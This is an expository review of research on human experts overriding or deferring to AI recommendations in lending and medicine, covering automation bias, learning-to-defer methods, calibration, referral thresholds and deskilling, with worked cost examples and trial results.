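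People can sometimes detect errors without being told about them. Chouldechova (2022) and her co-authors studied a hotline for reports of child abuse, where call workers saw a risk score and decided whether to investigate. A software fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Workers generally followed the tool, but were less likely to when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family, so they could notice a score that didn't fit. The loan evaluators did something similar when an algorithm's reasons conflicted.

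### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and accept a recommendation they should have overridden. The tendency to do this is called automation bias, and in the loan example it would leave the model's 100 errors uncorrected.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system affected 27 radiologists' ratings of 50 mammograms. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at about 82 and 45 per cent, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

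Language models can have a similar effect. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and access to a language model's recommendations to 44 physicians who had been trained to use AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. That half had an average diagnostic score of about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the other half. The trial was small, and real patients would give a doctor more chances to notice an error than written cases do, but the result suggests that a short course on AI is not enough protection against wrong recommendations.

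A low override rate is therefore no evidence that clinicians are checking the system. Yang and colleagues cite a study that found the same problem outside medicine, where recruiters screened CVs less well because they relied too much on a high-quality AI.

### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. They tended to fall below that better performer when making decisions, and did better when creating something, such as a text. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

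The studies that *Man and machine* reviews are consistent with this. In one experiment, algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. In another, people who received advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but considerably less accurately than the algorithm. The advice also affected high-risk black and white defendants differently, although it reduced false alarms for both groups.

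The better of the two isn't always the relevant comparison. A hospital that must involve a doctor whenever it uses AI needs to know whether its doctors do better with it than without it, while a lender that could legally automate a decision needs to know whether its officers improve on the model's decisions. In Wang and colleagues' loan experiment, an exception to the average result, the evaluators improved on an algorithm that was already very accurate.

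### What happens to an override afterwards

The company behind the slider could not learn directly from the lenders' adjustments, because its system did not save them. An organisation that wants to know whether its overrides work has to record the recommendation, the version of the model that made it, the expert's change, her reason and the outcome.

Many systems collect reasons as codes that the expert picks from a list. Suppose the officer in the first example gives one of two reasons for each of her 80 overrides:

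| Reason | Overrides | Correct | Mistaken | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document contradicts the model's data | 30 | 25 | 5 | −20 |
| General impression of the applicant | 50 | 20 | 30 | +10 |

Together, the overrides reduce errors from 100 to 90. If the bank allowed only the first kind, errors would fall to 80. But once officers know this, some may choose the first code for every override. The bank could prevent that by asking them to attach the document. Free text takes longer to analyse, but it can reveal reasons that are not on the list. The comments at the Chinese lender were useful to researchers partly because officers could mention a lawsuit or a family's support in their own words.

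A bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so a log of a loan officer's overrides shows her mistaken approvals but not her mistaken refusals. That could make her too cautious. Her approvals of people the model would have refused also provide repayment records that the model's training data would otherwise lack.

The bank may then want to retrain its model on the overrides, which is safe only if it distinguishes the officer's decision from the outcome. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studied bank managers who often changed a scorecard's credit ratings. Fairly simple models could predict the managers' final ratings with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The managers relied mainly on financial figures that the scorecard already summarised, and gave less weight to qualitative factors such as the quality of the borrower's management.

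A model that reproduces managers' ratings this well has learned to predict their decisions, which may be wrong. In the example where 50 of 80 overrides are mistaken, a team that treated the final decisions as correct answers would train its next model on 120 errors. The new model would also agree with the officers more often, so the override rate would fall and the system would appear to have improved. If the officers wrongly refused most restaurants, the retrained model would start refusing them too, and the bank would have no repayment records from the refused applicants with which to correct it.

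Training the model on repayment avoids copying the officers' opinions, although it still leaves out everyone they refused. Overrides may be more useful as a guide to what information the model lacks. If officers are often right when an existing client has recommended the applicant, developers can add that fact as an input and test whether predictions improve. Officers would then no longer need to override for that reason, but they would have an incentive to report a recommendation when they wanted a loan approved. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier research on loan officers who had incentives to manipulate recorded information in this way.

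In medicine, an override can also change the outcome that would have shown whether the recommendation was right. If a doctor rejects a recommendation to send a patient home and treats her instead, the patient's recovery does not show whether she needed treatment. A hospital could have independent doctors review a sample of such cases without telling them who made which decision, but the reviewers may disagree.

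### When an override is likely to help

An override is most clearly useful when the expert has a relevant fact the model lacks or can point to a specific inconsistency in its output. This fits the trade lenders' results with opaque firms, the officers' comments in Zhejiang and the loan evaluators who noticed contradictory reasons. A difficult case or a strong feeling is a weaker reason to override. Lu makes a related distinction in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), saying that people handle uncommon or new situations well, while AI does well where there is a lot of data.

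Experts may ignore a relevant fact if they gain from doing so. A loan officer with a sales target can override a recommendation to approve a bad loan, and a judge who fears blame can be too cautious. The Chinese lender reduced most of these problems by counting defaults in its reviews, but its officers still did worse when they were tired or had a complicated application, so employers need to consider workload as well as pay.

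The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The slider and loan-evaluation experiments randomly assigned people to different designs, while the Zhejiang study only compared situations that arose naturally. Most of the lending research also measures profit or default and leaves out what refused applicants lose.

A bank could start with different rules for overriding a refusal and overriding an approval. With the costs in the first example, an officer should have strong evidence before approving someone the model would refuse, because more than five in six of these overrides have to be right. She could refuse an application on weaker evidence without costing the bank money, but this would turn away many people who would have repaid. A bank that cares about those applicants should add their losses to the $2,000, which raises the standard for a refusal and lowers it for an approval.

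## Deciding which cases reach the expert

A loan officer can override only the recommendations she sees. If a bank's software decides most applications alone and sends her the rest, the rule that divides them determines which cases she can intervene in. Researchers call this handover deferral. She may have the time, information and authority to review every application she receives, but she has no influence on the others.

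### When a referral is worth its cost

The software should refer a case when its own expected cost is higher than the expert's:

model's chance of error × cost of an error > expert's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of review

Suppose a mistake costs $1,000, the expert is wrong 5 per cent of the time and each review costs $30. Referring a case to the expert then has an expected cost of 0.05 × $1,000 + $30 = $80. If the model is 90 per cent confident, letting it decide has an expected cost of $100, so the software refers the case. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected cost falls to $50, so the software decides without the expert. The two options have the same expected cost when the model is 92 per cent confident.

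Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a day. The model is 99 per cent confident about 600 of them, 95 per cent about 200, 90 per cent about 100 and 70 per cent about the last 100.

| Applications the expert receives | Number | Mistakes by model and expert together | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56 | $56,000 |
| Those at 70% | 100 | 31 | $34,000 |
| Those at 70% and 90% | 200 | 26 | $32,000 |
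| Those at 70%, 90% and 95% | 400 | 26 | $38,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | $80,000 |

Sending her everything leaves almost as many mistakes as sending her nothing, because she is less accurate than the model on the 600 easy applications. Higher stakes would not change this. Even if a mistake cost $100,000, the dividing line would rise only to just below her own accuracy of 95 per cent.

The table assumes she is equally good at every kind of case. An application whose contradictory documents confuse the model may confuse her too. If she is wrong about 10 per cent of such applications, referring one costs $130, and the software should keep those on which the model is 90 per cent confident. Applying the rule therefore requires her error rate on similar cases, which is harder to estimate than her average.

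### Mistakes that reach nobody

The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 95 per cent confidence, it is right about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose it is right on only 85 per cent of those 200 applications. It then makes 30 mistakes instead of 10, at a cost of $30,000, when referring all 200 would have cost $16,000. The software still doesn't refer them, because the reported confidence is still 95 per cent. An underconfident model would instead fill the expert's list with cases that she cannot improve.

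Even a perfectly calibrated model makes 6 mistakes among the 600 applications it scores at 99 per cent confidence, and no expert sees them. Referring all 600 to the expert would not solve this, because she would make about 30 mistakes of her own. The greater danger is a new fault that leaves the confidence high. If an employer changes its payslip layout and the software misreads every one with 99 per cent confidence, the fault could continue for months.

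A bank can look for such faults by sending the expert a random sample of the cases the software decided alone. But in a sample of 200, an expert who is wrong 5 per cent of the time would disagree with the model about ten times even if the model had made no mistakes. The bank therefore has to settle each disagreement, either by asking a second expert or, for approved loans, by waiting to see whether the borrower repays.

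### Training a system to defer

The simplest deferral system estimates the model's accuracy and the expert's accuracy separately and gives the case to whichever is higher. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the two parts together. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the expert handles the case. During training, "ask the expert" is one more answer that the system can give, and it earns credit on every past case that the expert got right. If reviews are free and all mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to defer when

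highest probability the model gives to any answer ≤ probability that the expert is right about this case

Training the model together with the rule that decides which cases reach the expert lets the model specialise in cases the expert handles less well. Suppose a small model cannot learn to recognise both wrist and rib fractures well, and would be mediocre at both if trained alone. If the clinic's radiologist almost never misses a wrist fracture, joint training can devote the model to ribs and send the wrist cases to her. Mozannar and Sontag demonstrate this with two artificial groups of data, and most of their tests used simulated experts.

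The method requires a record of the expert's past decisions, and it fits the model to that particular expert. If she retired and her successor was weak on wrists, neither the model nor the new expert would be good at them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deal with experts whose performance changes.

Tests with real experts are rare. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays, made both with and without AI assistance. It compared ordinary deferral with a version that could also show the radiologist the AI's opinion when referring a case.

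| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the AI's opinion | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral | 92.0% |
| Deferral with the third option | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral brought no benefit here, while the version with three options did much better and referred about 38 per cent of cases. It did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart. With only that input, it must have made the same choice about a given finding on every X-ray. A hospital could print such a rule on one page, and its radiologists could dispute it line by line.

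The evidence is still thin. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into a single composite reader, and no radiologist read scans live under the new rule. For two larger datasets, the researchers had to simulate both the AI and the assisted radiologists. In those tests, ordinary deferral outperformed the AI and the radiologists, with or without AI assistance, and the three-option version again did better still.

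### What a referred case looks like

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that experts see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3 per cent of the scans in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods could refer a tenth of all scans, they referred between 38 and 48 per cent of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital may welcome this concentration, but the software still handled more than half of the scans with a collapsed lung.

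The researchers then asked 226 lay people to classify 150 galaxy images each, all referred by a deferral system, as smooth or not smooth. People whose images were mostly of one type, smooth or not, were less accurate on that type than people with a balanced set. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after giving the same one many times in a row. That explanation comes from exploratory analysis, and radiologists may not react as lay people do. But accuracy in this experiment depended on which cases the system sent, and most deferral methods assume that an expert's accuracy doesn't.

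### One reader or two

In MASAI, the largest trial of AI-directed human review, the software made a narrower choice, assigning each mammogram to one radiologist or two. Swedish screening normally uses two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, but it could not clear anyone alone. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

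| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening did not detect them, were the main test of whether reducing human reading did harm. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports a 12 per cent reduction in these cancers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as it had set out to do, but did not establish that interval cancers fell.

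An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44 per cent less screen-reading work, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If work means the number of readings, 100 examinations would need about 112 readings instead of 200, so roughly one examination in eight would still get a second reader.

MASAI is much stronger evidence than the deferral experiments because it followed real patients. But the same women's scans received both the referral rule and the detection help, so the trial can't separate their effects. It also doesn't support letting software clear mammograms without a radiologist, because when the software wrongly chose single reading, one radiologist still had a chance to find the cancer.

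### A score or a plain yes

Once a case reaches the expert, the designer has to choose how much of the model's confidence to show. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this choice with 149 US loan specialists who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided 50 simplified versions of real applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents per correct decision.

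| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's estimated chance of repayment, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists made better decisions when they saw only whether a score was above a cut-off than when they saw the full score, but only with the right cut-off. They gave their own impressions too much weight. A specialist who disliked an application might refuse it despite a score of 60. If she sees only "Yes, above 50", she can't tell a 60 from a 95 and is more likely to approve it. The specialists were also about 7 per cent faster with this message than with the full score.

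Fifty was the right cut-off because the experiment weighted both kinds of mistake equally. For the lender in the previous section, who loses $10,000 on a default and $2,000 by refusing a good borrower, the cut-off should be about 83.

The experiment represents a particular situation, in which the AI alone would have been right 82 per cent of the time and the specialists knew nothing about the applicants that it didn't. Anything that made them follow it more closely would therefore help. But a trade lender who has just spoken to the customer may know something the model doesn't. She needs to know whether its estimate was 51 or 99 to judge how strong her own evidence must be to override it. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues in which coarser predictions were no more helpful than full ones.

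Three categories keep more of the information than two. The automated underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy US mortgages from lenders, use labels such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". "Refer" marks a case as needing human judgement without pushing the lender towards an answer.

### How many cases one person can take

Referrals and alerts compete for the expert's time. Sun and colleagues warn that an AI system can increase clinicians' workload if it raises many false alarms, even if it catches most diseases.

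| Alert setting | Infections caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 99 | 8% | 9 hours |
| Strict | 8 | 30 | 21% | 3 hours 10 minutes |

On the sensitive setting, a nurse could dismiss 92 per cent of the alerts and still be doing her job perfectly, so the hospital should count how many of the nine real infections she dismissed rather than her overall dismissal rate. The strict setting misses one more patient a day, but if the volume of false alarms on the sensitive setting led her to overlook two of the nine, the strict setting would be safer as well as quicker.

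The same reasoning applies to the loan example. Developers often set the threshold so that the system refers a fixed share of cases, such as 10 per cent, so the expert's list doubles when applications do. A bank could instead fix the number she receives and send her the cases where she is likely to help most. Referring an application saves $220 at 70 per cent confidence but only $20 at 90 per cent. If she can review only 100 a day, sending her those at 70 per cent keeps $22,000 of the possible $24,000 saving. If reviewing all 200 applications at these two levels tired her enough to raise her error rate from 5 to 8 per cent, the total cost would be $38,000, compared with $34,000 for the shorter list.

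### Losing practice

An expert who works with AI every day may also become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight polyps during bowel examinations and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

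In colonoscopies done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the software on, the share was 25.3 per cent, which is higher than 22.4 per cent but no better than before the software arrived. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

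The study did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

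It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", and their paper suggests that doctors may become less motivated and focused without the software. To rule out other causes, the paper also argues that the skills of such experienced people were unlikely to change much within a few months, but this counts equally against a loss of skill. A lapse in attention fits the short period better, and an employer might be able to reverse it more easily.

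The software in Poland assisted with examinations but did not take any over, so the study is only indirect evidence about deferral. A system that keeps all the routine cases might do more damage to experts' skills. If the loan expert's error rate rose to 8 per cent through lack of practice, a referral would cost $110, and the dividing line would drop from 92 to 89 per cent. The software would then stop sending her the cases at 90 per cent confidence, and she would get even less practice. A system that regularly updates its estimate of her accuracy could produce such a spiral, though no study described here has measured one.

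The Decoder reports that experts have called for regular practice without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues do for people who oversee agents. The domain expert could get this practice by deciding a random sample of routine cases before seeing the model's answers. The bank would already need such a sample to look for cases where the model is confident but wrong.

### Who sets the threshold, and who can ask for a case

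Setting a threshold requires both measurements and a judgement about harm. Developers can measure how often the model and the expert are wrong, but they have no special knowledge of how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. If clinicians decided that a mistake in the first example cost $3,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would move from 92 to 94 per cent, and a case at 93 per cent confidence would go to a person.

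Experts shouldn't choose the threshold by instinct, though. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the loan specialists for their ideal threshold, many chose one above 50, although 50 had worked best and 70 had worked no better than having no AI. The researchers think this may be because lenders are trained to pick out clearly good applicants. A better method would be for experts to state the relative costs and for developers to show them what each threshold would have done with last month's cases, in a table like the one for the 1,000 applications.

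The threshold also affects the people whose cases the software sorts. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a class action in which plaintiffs accuse the US bank Wells Fargo of discriminating through its credit-scoring algorithm. The bank responds that the algorithm is an internal tool that sends riskier applicants to more experienced specialists. Even if that is all it does, a bank should check whether some groups wait longer or get refused more often because of where the software sends them.

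No threshold can account for a fact that isn't in the data. Suppose a credit officer hears that a shopping centre is about to close. The model remains 97 per cent confident about the shops that rent space there, so their applications never reach her. She could catch them by reviewing every decision the software made, but that would remove most of the reason for having it. A more practical design would let her search the cases the software is about to decide and place a standing request to see every application from that address.

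Her requests need some control, because when the model is 97 per cent confident about an ordinary application, she is more likely to be wrong than it is. The bank could ask her to give a reason for each request and later compare her decisions with what the software would have done. If applications she requests for one reason often turn out to need a different decision from the software's, developers can add that reason to the referral rule, so that such cases also reach colleagues who haven't heard the news.
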